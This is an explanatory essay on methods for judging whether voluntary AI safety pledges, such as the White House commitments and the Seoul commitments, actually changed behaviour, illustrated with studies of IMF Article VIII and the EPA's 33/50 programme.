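# How to tell whether non-binding AI commitments changed what governments and companies did

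## What it means to say that a pledge changed behaviour

A non-binding commitment is a public promise by a government or company that no law obliges it to keep. Since 2023, governments and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many such promises, often at an international summit or a White House event, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. These promises matter because most of the effort to manage AI risk is still voluntary, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies.

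Governments that sponsor the pledges present them as achievements. In a foreword to that review, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, wrote of "the success of the landmark Summits" at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. When six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, President Donald Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

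Critics see much less in such pledges. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center said in response to an earlier White House pledge that "voluntary commitments are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" (quoted in Common Dreams). *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the new accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

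A pledge's sponsors and critics can cite the same actions to support opposite conclusions. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. A sponsor can argue that these companies were keeping a promise. A critic can reply that they would have written the frameworks anyway because regulation was coming. Since both accept the count, recounting the frameworks would not settle whether the pledge led to them.

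Four AI commitments are at the centre of the argument:

- July 2023, the White House: seven companies made eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.
- November 2023, Bletchley Park in England: governments at the first AI Safety Summit agreed a declaration on AI risks, including those from the most advanced systems.
- May 2024, Seoul: leading AI organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
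- September 2026, the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits.

### Keeping a promise, acting because of it, and reducing harm

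People who argue about these pledges tend to conflate three questions: whether the signer did what it promised, whether the promise caused the signer to do it, and whether doing it made anyone safer.

A signer complies with a pledge if it does what it promised, whatever the reason. The pledge's effect is the difference between what the signer did and what it would have done without the pledge. Harm reduction is a separate question, because a pledge can change a company's conduct without preventing any harm.

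Whether a company kept a pledge and whether the pledge changed its behaviour are separate questions. A company might promise to hire ten safety researchers and hire only six, when it would otherwise have hired two. It broke its promise, but the promise led to four extra hires. A rival that promised ten and hired ten would have kept its promise, but if it had already budgeted for all ten, the promise had no effect on its hiring. Neither company's hiring figures show whether any of the sixteen researchers prevented an accident.

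Most published scoring measures compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the 2023 pledge and found an average of a little over 50%. They did not present this as a measure of the pledge's effect, and they warn that a public commitment can give the illusion that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing. They recommend that signers publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, to help clarify whether they acted differently than they would have without the pledge.

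Scholars of international law debated the same question about treaties in the 1990s. One group had found that states mostly comply with the agreements they sign, and that enforcement has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted this finding but argued that high compliance doesn't show that treaties changed behaviour much, because most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway.

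They illustrated this with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching do any damage. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that has cut nothing. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rehearses less can choose easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, and she can conclude very little from her count of mistakes until she controls for the difficulty of the music. States also choose which treaties to join, and they avoid the ones they expect to have trouble complying with.

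Downs and colleagues proposed looking at the "depth" of an agreement, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without the agreement. They also gave a reason to expect shallow agreements where punishment is weak. In their model of two states with tariffs at 100 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to hold both sides to a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. Measuring either the change an agreement requires (its depth) or the change it caused (its effect) involves estimating what the state would have done without it, which cannot be observed.

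### The effect on signers, and the selection term

The textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, from *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, sets out the notation statisticians use to define a causal effect. Let Y be a behaviour, such as whether a firm publishes a safety policy (1 if it does, 0 if not). Each firm has two potential outcomes. Y1 is what it does if it signs the pledge, and Y0 is what it does if it doesn't sign. The effect of the pledge on that firm is Y1 − Y0. Nobody can compute this difference for a single firm, because the firm either signs or doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes happens.

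What one can hope to estimate is an average. Writing E for an average and a vertical bar for "among those that", the effect on signers is

E[Y1 − Y0 | signed]

An observer sees something else, namely the raw gap between signers and non-signers, E[Y1 | signed] − E[Y0 | not signed]. Subtract E[Y0 | signed] from this and add it back, and the gap splits into two parts:

raw gap = E[Y1 − Y0 | signed] + (E[Y0 | signed] − E[Y0 | not signed])

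The part in round brackets is the selection term, which is the difference that would have existed between the two groups if no one had signed. Selection here means that those already willing or able to act tend to be the ones who sign.

An invented example makes the sizes concrete. Ten firms sign a pledge to publish a safety policy and ten do not.

| | Ten signers | Ten non-signers |
|---|---|---|
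| Published a policy | 8 | 2 |
| Would have published with no pledge | 6 | 2 |

The raw gap between signers and non-signers is 80 percent minus 20 percent, or 60 points. The pledge's effect on signers is 80 minus 60, or 20 points. The other 40 points come from selection. Crediting the pledge with the whole gap overstates its effect threefold, but the pledge did have an effect, because two firms published that would not have done so without it.

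Real data contain only the top row, so we can't observe the 6 in the bottom row, and the top row alone is consistent with a wide range of effects. If all eight signers that published policies would have done so anyway, the effect is zero. If none of them would have, it is 80 points. It could even be minus 20 points, if all ten signers had policies on the way and two dropped them because signing had already earned them some goodwill. Narrowing this range requires evidence about how many signers would have published without the pledge, and counting policies more carefully doesn't provide it.

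Selection can also make a pledge look less effective than it was. *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* (Angrist and Pischke, 2008) illustrates the problem with a 2005 American survey that scored health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). People who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and everyone else averaged 2.07. Comparing these averages makes hospitals look harmful because people who go to hospital tend to be sicker to begin with, and that difference can be large enough to hide a real benefit. *Causal Inference: The Mixtape* gives a starker example, with ten imaginary cancer patients and a doctor who knows in advance which treatment suits each one. Surgery adds an average of 4.4 years to the lives of those who get it, but they still live 0.4 years less than the chemotherapy patients, because without surgery they would have lived 4.8 years less than those patients. AI pledges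 could look ineffective for the same reason if the firms most eager to sign were those trying to recover from an embarrassing incident.

The definition covers only signers. A 20-point effect on firms that signed is a poor guide to what the pledge would do to firms that refused, which may have refused because signing would have cost them more.

### Rival explanations of a kept promise

A company that does what a pledge calls for may simply have decided to do it before the pledge. The Associated Press observed of the September 2026 accord that the companies were already doing some of what it calls for, or had already promised to. Earlier plans leave evidence such as budgets, job advertisements and drafts, so the natural way to look for them is process tracing, which tests rival explanations of a single case against documents, dates and testimony.

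It is harder to rule out a common cause, which may lead a company both to sign a pledge and to act, without the pledge affecting the action. Coming regulation is the obvious candidate. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that internal controls and outside auditors already appear in state and federal draft rules, and a company that expects the law to require an auditor gives up little by promising one. Customers are another possible cause, because a company selling a model will describe its abilities whether or not the White House asks it to. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies they studied report what their models can do, and attributed this to market forces.

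Signatories can also relabel an old practice as fulfilling a new pledge. Part of the search that Wang and colleagues ran asked what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023" that might fit a given promise. The first companies signed in July 2023 and Apple a year later, so a practice older than the signature could earn the point. That is fair when measuring compliance, since a firm that already does what it promises is keeping its promise, but it would be badly inaccurate as a measure of the pledge's effect.

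Finally, the pledge may change only what a company discloses. Wang and colleagues awarded a point only where they found adequate public documentation from the company. A firm that has guarded against insider theft for years would therefore go from zero to one if it described the programme on its website after signing, even though its security had not changed. The score would also stay at zero for a firm that tightened its security without publishing anything about it. More disclosure may be valuable in itself, but it is a different outcome from safer conduct and should be measured separately.

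Prior plans and common causes distort the estimate of what signers would have done anyway, and choosing the signers by lottery would solve both problems. Relabelling and disclosure distort the measurement of behaviour itself, so a lottery would not reduce the error they cause.

### Anticipation and spillover

Two further problems concern when and where an effect shows up. Both can make a pledge that worked look like one that failed.

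Anticipation means that a signer changes its behaviour before the signing date because it expects the commitment. Companies know about a White House ceremony before the day it takes place. Suppose that, in the example above, the two firms that adopted policies because of the pledge published them a month before the ceremony to have something to show there. Eight of the ten signers then have a policy on the day of signing, and eight still do a year later. A before-and-after comparison finds no change, because the baseline already includes the true effect of 20 points. Downs and colleagues suggested that, for want of anything better, one could estimate the counterfactual from the status quo at signing or from the trend in the years before. They called both methods crude, and anticipation can bias both. A baseline from before the first rumour of the pledge is safer. The comparison can also overstate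 the effect, if a company delays a finished policy for some months to announce it at a summit.

Spillover is a change among non-signers that the commitment caused. Suppose the pledge leads large customers to ask every supplier for a safety policy, and two more non-signers publish one. Now four non-signers in ten have a policy, and the raw gap shrinks from 60 points to 40. An analyst who knows that selection accounts for exactly 40 points would subtract them, get zero, and conclude that the pledge had no effect. But it changed what two signers and two non-signers did, twice as many firms as without spillover. Difference-in-differences has the same problem, because it subtracts the change among non-signers from the change among signers.

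Simmons (2010) cautions in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of research on treaties, that studies treating ratification as the intervention may underestimate a treaty's influence, because states that never ratified can absorb its norms too. Signatories and non-signatories are especially hard to separate in AI. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations had joined the list by February 2025, so some of the firms suited to a comparison group in 2024 would soon sign.

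Y0, the outcome without the pledge, can mean what a firm does when it stays out of a pledge that others have signed, or what it does if the pledge never existed. The two are equal if other firms' signing doesn't affect the firm, which standard methods assume. These methods also assume that all signers take on the same commitments, which was not quite true of the 2023 White House pledge. The July text covered models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September text covered models more powerful than the signer's own best, a much lower threshold for a smaller company.

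### Where informed people disagree

People who think pledges work usually say they do so through reputation. Simmons traces the idea to Robert Keohane, who argued in the 1980s that governments keep agreements partly to protect their reputation and partly for fear of retaliation. She says reputation has less influence when others cannot easily observe the behaviour, or when the parties do not expect to deal with each other much in future. She adds that scholars commonly assert that breaking a treaty harms a government's reputation more than breaking a political promise. There is also some survey evidence that people object more to a policy when told that it violates international law. AI pledges lack that legal standing. If they work through reputation, they should mainly affect conduct that outsiders can see, such as whether a company posts a policy on its website, and have little effect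 on how it guards its servers.

The sceptical view is that a pledge only reveals who was willing. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) argues that compliance data alone cannot separate states that a commitment compels from states that signed because it asked little of them. Simmons links screening to burdens that states must bear before signing, which deter the insincere, and constraint to the consequences of a violation, which can restrain those who sign. The sceptical view is weaker for pledges that are easy to sign, because screening works only if signing is demanding enough to deter the insincere. If a one-page accord commits its signers to little beyond their present practice and states no consequences for ignoring it, the cynical can sign it as easily as the sincere, so a signature may reveal hardly anything about who is willing.

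A third camp holds that a pledge works mainly indirectly, by giving legislators agreed text to use in a later law. The documents offer some support for this view. The September 2026 accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", the companies that signed in 2023 undertook to follow their commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, and Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements. But where draft rules came before the pledge, the pledge's drafters may have copied from them. The usual comparison between signers and non-signers is also unsuited to detecting this indirect effect, because a law binds both groups, and the gap between them shrinks the more completely the pledge succeeds in this way.

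Others argue that the samples are too small to show whether a pledge had an effect, and the arithmetic gives them a strong case. Suppose a lottery had picked the ten signers in the example, which would remove selection, and that eight signers and six non-signers then published. If the pledge had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the signers' favour about 31 times in 100. A researcher would need roughly 80 firms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 20 points at the conventional 5 percent threshold. Sixteen companies signed the 2023 White House pledge and six signed the 2026 one. Neither group was chosen by lottery, and most of the companies that stayed out are poor matches for OpenAI or Google. Wang and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better. Treaties and older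 industrial pledges have more signers and longer records, so they are a fairer test of whether effect can be separated from selection.

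## IMF Article VIII: do agreements constrain governments or select the willing?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. Three political science papers used one clause of its founding treaty, Article VIII, to test whether a promise changes what governments do. Article VIII is binding in international law, so findings about it don't transfer directly to AI pledges, but it is worth studying for the methods. The three papers used largely the same data, and their estimates range from almost no effect to 27 percentage points.

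A government that accepts Article VIII needs the IMF's approval to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports, interest and family remittances. If an importer owes a foreign supplier dollars, for example, the authorities have to let it obtain them. The rule does not cover movements of investment capital. Governments have a motive to break the rule when dollars are scarce or when they want to favour some imports over others.

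A country that joins the IMF can keep its existing restrictions, with no deadline for removing them, and chooses when, if ever, to accept Article VIII. Once it accepts, it cannot withdraw its acceptance. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, estimated that a member had about a 25 percent chance of accepting within five years of joining and a 50 percent chance within 31 years. The IMF's *Annual Report on Exchange Arrangements and Exchange Restrictions 2018* (2019) belongs to a series that began in 1950 and covers members whether or not they have accepted the clause. Researchers can therefore compare members that have accepted with those that have not yet done so in any year, and can look up how each country behaved before it accepted.

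Governments face few direct consequences for breaking the rule. Simmons found that the IMF had used its formal penalties very sparingly. When Trinidad and Tobago kept a restriction that the IMF had not approved, an IMF spokesperson described "a cooperative approach" of encouraging members to drop such measures (Stabroek News, *IMF wants Trinidad Govt to end foreign exchange restrictions*). If acceptance constrains governments at all, it probably does so mainly through reputation, which is also how people usually say AI pledges work.

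The acceptance procedure favours governments that are already willing to comply. In a June 1960 decision, the IMF advised members to remove their restrictions as far as possible before accepting Article VIII, and to satisfy themselves that they were unlikely to need them again. A government that follows this advice complies from the day it accepts, whether or not the treaty influences it afterwards.

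### Simmons's estimate

Simmons used records for 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, about 3,100 country-years, to examine whether each country had a restriction in each year. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Jana von Stein's reanalysis of the same data, reports that signers had restrictions in 350 of 1,354 country-years (26 percent) and non-signers in 1,326 of 1,746 (76 percent). Some of this 50-point gap is due to selection.

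To account for economic conditions, Simmons fitted a logit model, which predicts the odds of an event (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). She controlled for swings in export and import prices, the balance of payments, currency reserves, growth and the use of IMF loans. She also controlled for the time since a country's last restriction, because countries that have recently restricted payments tend to do so again.

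The coefficient on acceptance was −1.11, so acceptance multiplied the odds of a restriction by e^−1.11, or about 0.33. Without acceptance, a country in average economic conditions with a recent restriction had an 87 percent chance of restricting, or odds of 6.7 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.33 gives 2.2 to 1, or a 69 percent chance. Simmons therefore estimated that acceptance lowered the chance of a restriction by 18 percentage points.

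The estimated effect peaked at about 27 points two years after a country's last restriction and had almost disappeared by the sixth year. Simmons attributed this timing to reputation, since a government that has recently lapsed has the most to gain from convincing markets that it is serious. But part of the pattern follows from the model's arithmetic. Cutting the odds by two-thirds lowers a probability most when it starts at around 63 percent, and the drop is then 27 points, so the published peak is as large as the coefficient allows. Any model of this form would produce a similar rise and fall as the risk of restrictions faded with time, even if governments cared equally about their reputations in every year. Simmons reports that letting the effect vary over time did not substantially change her conclusion about acceptance.

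She knew that governments don't accept at random. She found that a ten-point rise in the share of a region's members that had accepted was associated with a 31 percent higher rate of acceptance among the rest. But she didn't separately correct for selection when she estimated the effect of acceptance on restrictions. She explained in a footnote that it was not obvious how to construct an instrument, a variable that affects restrictions only by affecting acceptance. She added that a reviewer thought the economic control variables would probably deal with the problem.

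### Modelling who signs

Von Stein doubted this and looked at what countries did before they signed. Over roughly the last four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent. Even with Simmons's economic controls, countries within four years of signing were 18 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than other non-signers, and their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. Even decades before signing, future signers had restrictions less often than countries that never signed.

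Restrictions may have fallen before signing because governments were preparing to sign (anticipation), but von Stein thought it more likely that the governments that signed were already willing to remove them (selection). IMF officials usually pressed for open payments first and raised the legal commitment later. Restrictions also became somewhat more common again about two years after signing, which is odd if governments had been trying to build a good reputation. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that anticipation is part of a treaty's effect, and that counting it would make the effect of Article VIII larger than Simmons had first reported. The records cannot settle this disagreement because they show when a government changed its policy but not why, which cabinet papers or correspondence with the IMF might reveal.

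Some of the reasons for signing are hard to measure, such as how committed a country's leaders are to open markets. Von Stein therefore used a selection model, which estimates the decision to sign and the later behaviour together. In simplified form, it has three equations:

tendency to sign = measured causes of signing + µ

signer's tendency to restrict = measured causes of restrictions + ε(S)

non-signer's tendency to restrict = measured causes of restrictions + ε(N)

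A government signs, or restricts payments, when the relevant tendency is above zero. µ and the ε terms stand for everything the researcher has not measured. The equations are linked by ρ, the correlation between µ and each ε. If ρ is zero, the unmeasured reasons for signing are unrelated to restrictions and don't bias an ordinary regression. If ρ is negative, governments with strong unmeasured reasons to sign also tend to avoid restrictions, so an ordinary regression overstates how much the treaty reduced restrictions.

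Researchers cannot observe µ, but they can infer something about it from countries' unexpected decisions. A country that signs when its measured traits made signing unlikely probably had a high µ. If such countries also restrict payments less than their economic conditions would predict, the estimate of ρ is negative. Von Stein estimated ρ at −0.53 for signers, which was clearly different from zero, and −0.34 for non-signers, which could have been chance. She thought this difference made sense because the IMF can discourage an unready country from signing but cannot make a ready one sign.

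After allowing for these correlations, she estimated that signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions and had almost no effect after that, whereas the standard model had given 23 points for the second year. She calculated that selection accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the standard estimate.

The correction relies on assumptions that are hard to check. One is that the unmeasured causes follow a joint normal distribution, a two-dimensional bell curve. Another is that the variables that appear only in the signing equation affect a country's restrictions only by influencing whether it signs. Variables that meet this condition are rare. The share of neighbours that have signed may not, for example, because competition with those neighbours could also affect a government's restrictions directly.

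### The reply and the matched comparison

Simmons and Hopkins objected to both assumptions and also found a technical fault. Von Stein's signing equation included a marker for the years after a country had signed. Only signers can have this marker, so a larger coefficient on it always fits the data better. This means no best estimate exists, but the software still reports one. In this case, 1,232 observations had a predicted probability of signing above 0.999999.

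Simmons and Hopkins also pointed out that von Stein had changed several things at once and attributed the whole difference to selection. Simmons had used splines, which are smooth curves, to describe how the risk of a restriction falls with time. Von Stein used separate markers for zero years and one year since the last restriction. Simmons's model with those markers and no correction for selection estimates a 12.4 percentage point reduction in the chance of a restriction one year after the last one. This is almost the same as the 12.9 points that Simmons and Hopkins got from the selection model. To isolate selection, they ran von Stein's model with ρ fixed at zero and again with ρ free to vary. The table gives the estimated reductions in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

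| Years since last restriction | ρ fixed at zero | ρ free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 (9.5 to 18.3) | 9.8 (5.9 to 14.2) |
| 1 | 16.4 (2.6 to 30.8) | 12.9 (−3.5 to 28.5) |
| 2 | 2.3 (−4.2 to 9.3) | 1.2 (−5.7 to 8.8) |

On these figures, unmeasured selection accounts for only about 4 points in the first two rows. The rerun doesn't quite match von Stein's published results, where the 13-point effect appears in the first year and there is almost no effect in the second.

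This objection also weakens the original finding. If a choice about how to model time can roughly halve the estimate, the 27 points depended on that choice, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledged. Von Stein made her choice because so many observations had zero years since the last restriction that the usual routine for fitting the splines had placed two of its three bend points in the same spot.

Von Stein estimated that signing would have had a 10-point effect on a typical non-signer. Simmons and Hopkins used her model to estimate the effect on a typical signer, which is the case that matters here, and got 14 points.

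To depend less on modelling choices, they used matching, which pairs each signer with a non-signer that looked the same beforehand. They divided the data into six-year windows. For each of 66 signers, the window covered the four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after. The possible matches were 1,634 other windows that did not overlap with these.

For every window, they estimated a propensity score, the probability of signing given a country's measured traits. It averaged 0.43 for signers and 0.02 for the rest, so most of the 1,634 windows were useless as comparisons. They then matched signers with non-signers that had similar propensity scores and had restricted payments equally often in the four years beforehand. They included a country's openness to capital flows, membership of the world trade system and level of democracy as stand-ins for political will. They found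 matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signers, depending on how they filled in missing data.

Signers were 17.7 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments in the year of signing (95 percent interval −0.7 to 35.6), and 24.2 points less likely the following year (3.9 to 43.1). These estimates are close to Simmons's original ones, but they are also consistent with von Stein's estimate of 13 points, which lies inside both intervals. Matching also doesn't adjust for unmeasured causes that the measured ones don't capture, which was von Stein's main concern.

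The matched signers were also an unusual group. In one matched dataset, they had restrictions in 70.5 percent of cases at the start of the window and still had them in 65.9 percent in the year before signing. Countries that had lifted restrictions well before signing were apparently hard to match. Among the signers that were matched, a fall in restrictions in the year of signing may reflect a condition of entry, because the IMF has generally not let members accept Article VIII while restrictions were in place. Lifting restrictions to be allowed to sign is a real effect of the treaty, but it is different from keeping a promise in a later crisis, and one year of follow-up is too short to test that.

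### Screening and constraining at once

Simmons and Hopkins' theoretical argument doesn't depend on these numbers. If governments signed at random, markets would learn nothing from a signature, and a government would stake little of its reputation by signing. A treaty that constrains should therefore attract mostly governments that intend to comply. But a government can sign because it sincerely intends to keep payments open, then face a collapse in export prices that it did not foresee. Fear of looking unreliable may then lead it to keep them open longer than a similar government that never signed. So evidence that a treaty screens its members doesn't show that it fails to constrain them.

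A government willing to accept Article VIII would probably go longer than others without restricting current payments, even if it never signed. Detecting whether the agreement constrains governments therefore requires comparing signatories with non-signatories that were equally willing to sign.

### Two later tools for unmeasured willingness

Yonatan Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, estimated a state's general willingness to take on commitments from the other treaties it had joined or stayed out of. Political scientists have long used votes to place legislators on a scale, where those who vote alike sit close together. Lupu did the same for states by treating each decision to join a treaty as a vote. He then used the states' positions on the scale to compare those that joined human rights treaties with similar states that did not. The method can miss reasons specific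 to one treaty. For example, a new finance minister's support for free markets could affect both the acceptance of Article VIII and the lifting of restrictions, but may never show up in the country's record on torture or fishing agreements.

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to erase a result. A simple version is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017. If one group is R times as likely as another to do something, the E-value is R + √(R(R − 1)). In Simmons and Hopkins' lowest estimate, non-signers have a 24 percent chance of returning to restrictions a year after the last one, and signers have an 11 percent chance. R is then about 2.2 and the E-value about 3.8. Suppose the unmeasured cause is a lukewarm attitude to open markets. To explain the whole gap, this attitude would have to be about 3.8 times as common among non-signers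 as among otherwise similar signers and make restrictions about 3.8 times as likely. If one of these links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

Such a hidden cause would be powerful but not implausible. Simmons and Hopkins found that countries with open capital accounts accepted Article VIII at about five times the rate of others, so a government's attitude to markets can have a very strong influence on whether it signs. If the true effect is at the bottom of the 95 percent interval, only 8 points, a hidden cause with weaker links, of about 2.4, would be enough to explain it.

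### What carries over to AI declarations

Von Stein's check on behaviour before signing is the easiest part of this research to reuse. It needs no selection model, and it uncovered a large change that a comparison starting in the year of signing would have missed. For an AI pledge, researchers would look at what each signer was doing several years before signing and whether it was already moving in the promised direction. They could also check whether the sponsors admitted only signers that already complied.

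The statistical methods are much harder to apply to AI commitments because so few parties sign them. With about 45 matched pairs, Simmons and Hopkins got an interval 39 points wide for the year after signing. With ten pairs and equally noisy data, the interval would be over 80 points wide, which is compatible with almost any effect. A selection model needs even more data because it has to estimate the correlation between unmeasured causes as well as the effect. Lupu's approach would need a long list of pledges with varied membership, but the same few companies tend to sign most AI pledges.

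The timing of AI commitments also makes their effects harder to isolate than Article VIII's. Countries accepted Article VIII over several decades, so other events could be mistaken for the treaty's effect only if they repeatedly coincided with signing. Governments agreed the Bletchley declaration on a single occasion, and companies joined the 2023 White House pledge in three batches within about a year. If a single new draft law worried signers more than non-signers in those months, its effect could look exactly like the pledge's.

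AI has no equivalent of the IMF's yearly report, which covered the same questions for signers and non-signers, starting well before the signers made their promise. Wang and colleagues, for example, scored companies on the White House pledge only after those companies had signed it. Researchers cannot recover most of the missing data, but they could start a yearly record now to provide a baseline for the next pledge.

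## The US 33/50 chemicals programme: would firms have acted anyway?

In February 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The goal was to cut national releases by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, hence the name 33/50. No law obliged companies to join, and those that joined faced no penalty for doing nothing. The programme is therefore closer to an AI pledge than Article VIII is. It also left unusually good data.

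The data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that Congress created in 1986. All but small manufacturing plants must report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released or sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal, whether or not their owners have promised cuts. In its final record of the programme, EPA (1999) counted 10,167 companies with eligible plants. It had invited about 7,500 of them, beginning with the largest polluters in March 1991, and 1,294 joined. The joiners were about one in eight of the eligible companies, but they accounted for 62 percent of the releases in 1988.

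To join, a company only had to promise to reduce its emissions, according to *Toxic Substances* (1994), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Each company could set its own target and measure its progress from 1988 or any later year.

The programme appeared to succeed. National releases of the 17 chemicals fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, meeting the 50 percent reduction target a year early. They fell further, to 672 million pounds, in 1995. Of the 779 companies whose pledges EPA could measure against 1988 levels, 593 met or exceeded them.

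### The choice of 1988 as the baseline

EPA measured progress from 1988 because that was the latest year with data when it designed the programme. But it sent no invitations until 1991, and by 1990 releases had already fallen by 231 million pounds, almost half of what the 1992 target required. GAO calculated that about 40 percent of the reductions reported between 1988 and 1992 came before the programme began. Companies that never joined made about 26 percent of the reductions over the same period. Excluding both leaves the 246 million pounds that participating companies cut in 1991 and 1992, about 41 percent of the total reduction EPA had announced.

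If the baseline had been 1990, the programme would have missed both targets. Releases were 29 percent below the 1990 level in 1992 and 47 percent below it in 1995.

A baseline can also be too late. The largest single-year fall, 249 million pounds, came between 1990 and 1991. The programme probably didn't cause most of it, because the first invitations went out in March 1991 and most companies received theirs only in July. But a study with a 1991 baseline excludes the whole fall, including any part the programme may have caused.

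GAO also noted that releases of chemicals outside the programme fell by 34 percent from 1988 to 1992, compared with 40 percent for the 17 targeted chemicals. Something other than the pledges was clearly reducing pollution. Lower output may have been one cause. In an EPA survey of plants whose waste had changed between 1989 and 1990, nearly 70 percent attributed at least part of the change to production levels.

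### Difference-in-differences, step by step

Difference-in-differences uses the change among non-joiners to estimate how much joiners would have changed anyway. Suppose the average joiner released 100 tonnes a year before a programme and 60 tonnes after it, while the average non-joiner went from 80 tonnes to 64.

1. The change among joiners is 60 − 100 = −40 tonnes.
2. The change among non-joiners is 64 − 80 = −16 tonnes.
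3. The estimated effect is −40 − (−16) = −24 tonnes.

The method assumes that joiners would have gone from 100 tonnes to 84 without the programme. They went to 60, so it attributes the further 24-tonne cut to the programme.

The joiners in this example polluted more to begin with, and that does no harm. A raw comparison between the groups is right only if the selection term is zero. Difference-in-differences needs it only to stay the same over time. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption. With Y0 again standing for what a firm does if it doesn't join, it is

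E[Y0 after − Y0 before | joined] = E[Y0 after − Y0 before | did not join]

Once the programme starts, the left-hand side is a counterfactual.

Whether the assumption holds depends on the units. Non-joiners in the example cut their releases by 16 tonnes, or 20 percent. If joiners would also have cut theirs by 20 percent without the programme, they would have ended at 80 tonnes, and the estimated effect is 20 tonnes rather than 24. When two groups start at different levels, their releases can't fall by both the same tonnage and the same percentage. Percentages make more sense for pollution, since a large plant has more to cut.

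The usual test of parallel trends is to look at earlier years. If the two groups were already moving apart before the programme, it is hard to believe that they would have moved together afterwards. The final record from EPA has the figures to check this, in millions of pounds:

| | 1988 | 1990 | 1995 | Change 1988–90 | Change 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 935 | 743 | 338 | −20.5% | −54.6% |
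| Did not join | 562 | 522 | 335 | −7.1% | −35.8% |

The first assumption is that, without the programme, the trends would have been parallel in percentage terms from 1990. Joiners' releases would then have fallen by 35.8 percent, to 477 million pounds in 1995. They actually fell to 338 million, so on this assumption the programme cut joiners' 1995 releases by 139 million pounds, or 29 percent.

But the trends weren't parallel before 1991. Joiners were already cutting releases by 10.8 percent a year, and the others by 3.6 percent. During the programme the rates were 14.6 and 8.5 percent, so the gap narrowed slightly, from about 7 percentage points a year to 6. If the old gap had continued, joiners would have released about 323 million pounds in 1995, a little less than they actually did, so on that assumption the programme didn't reduce their releases.

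It isn't clear which assumption is better. Two years is a short record, and the early gap might have shrunk without the programme because companies tend to make the cheapest cuts first. EPA also recruited hardest among the companies with the largest releases in 1988, some of which had probably just had an unusually bad year. But Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to regulate toxic air pollution much more strictly, and heavy polluters may have hurried to cut releases before the new rules took effect. The effect probably lies between zero and 29 percent, but these figures can't narrow the range further.

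Even if the trends for joiners and other firms matched perfectly from 1988 to 1990, that would not prove they would have stayed parallel without the programme. For example, a new law that affected joiners more than others from 1991 onwards would make the trends diverge without showing up in the earlier figures.

### Chemicals that the law was already removing

Economists have tried to improve on this with data on individual firms and plants. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and corrected for self-selection, the problem that von Stein's model addressed for Article VIII. They found that joining led to a statistically significant decline in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993 and lowered firms' current return on investment. The lower return suggests that joiners did something costly and didn't just relabel what they already planned to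 do. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, an overview of seven voluntary programmes, put the largest effect at 28 percent, for 33/50.

Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer. The United States banned their production from 1996 under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, so companies had to stop using them whatever they had pledged. Releases of these two fell by 86 percent between 1990 and 1995, which accounts for about 27 percent of the total fall in those years. Without them, releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 40 percent during the programme instead of 47.

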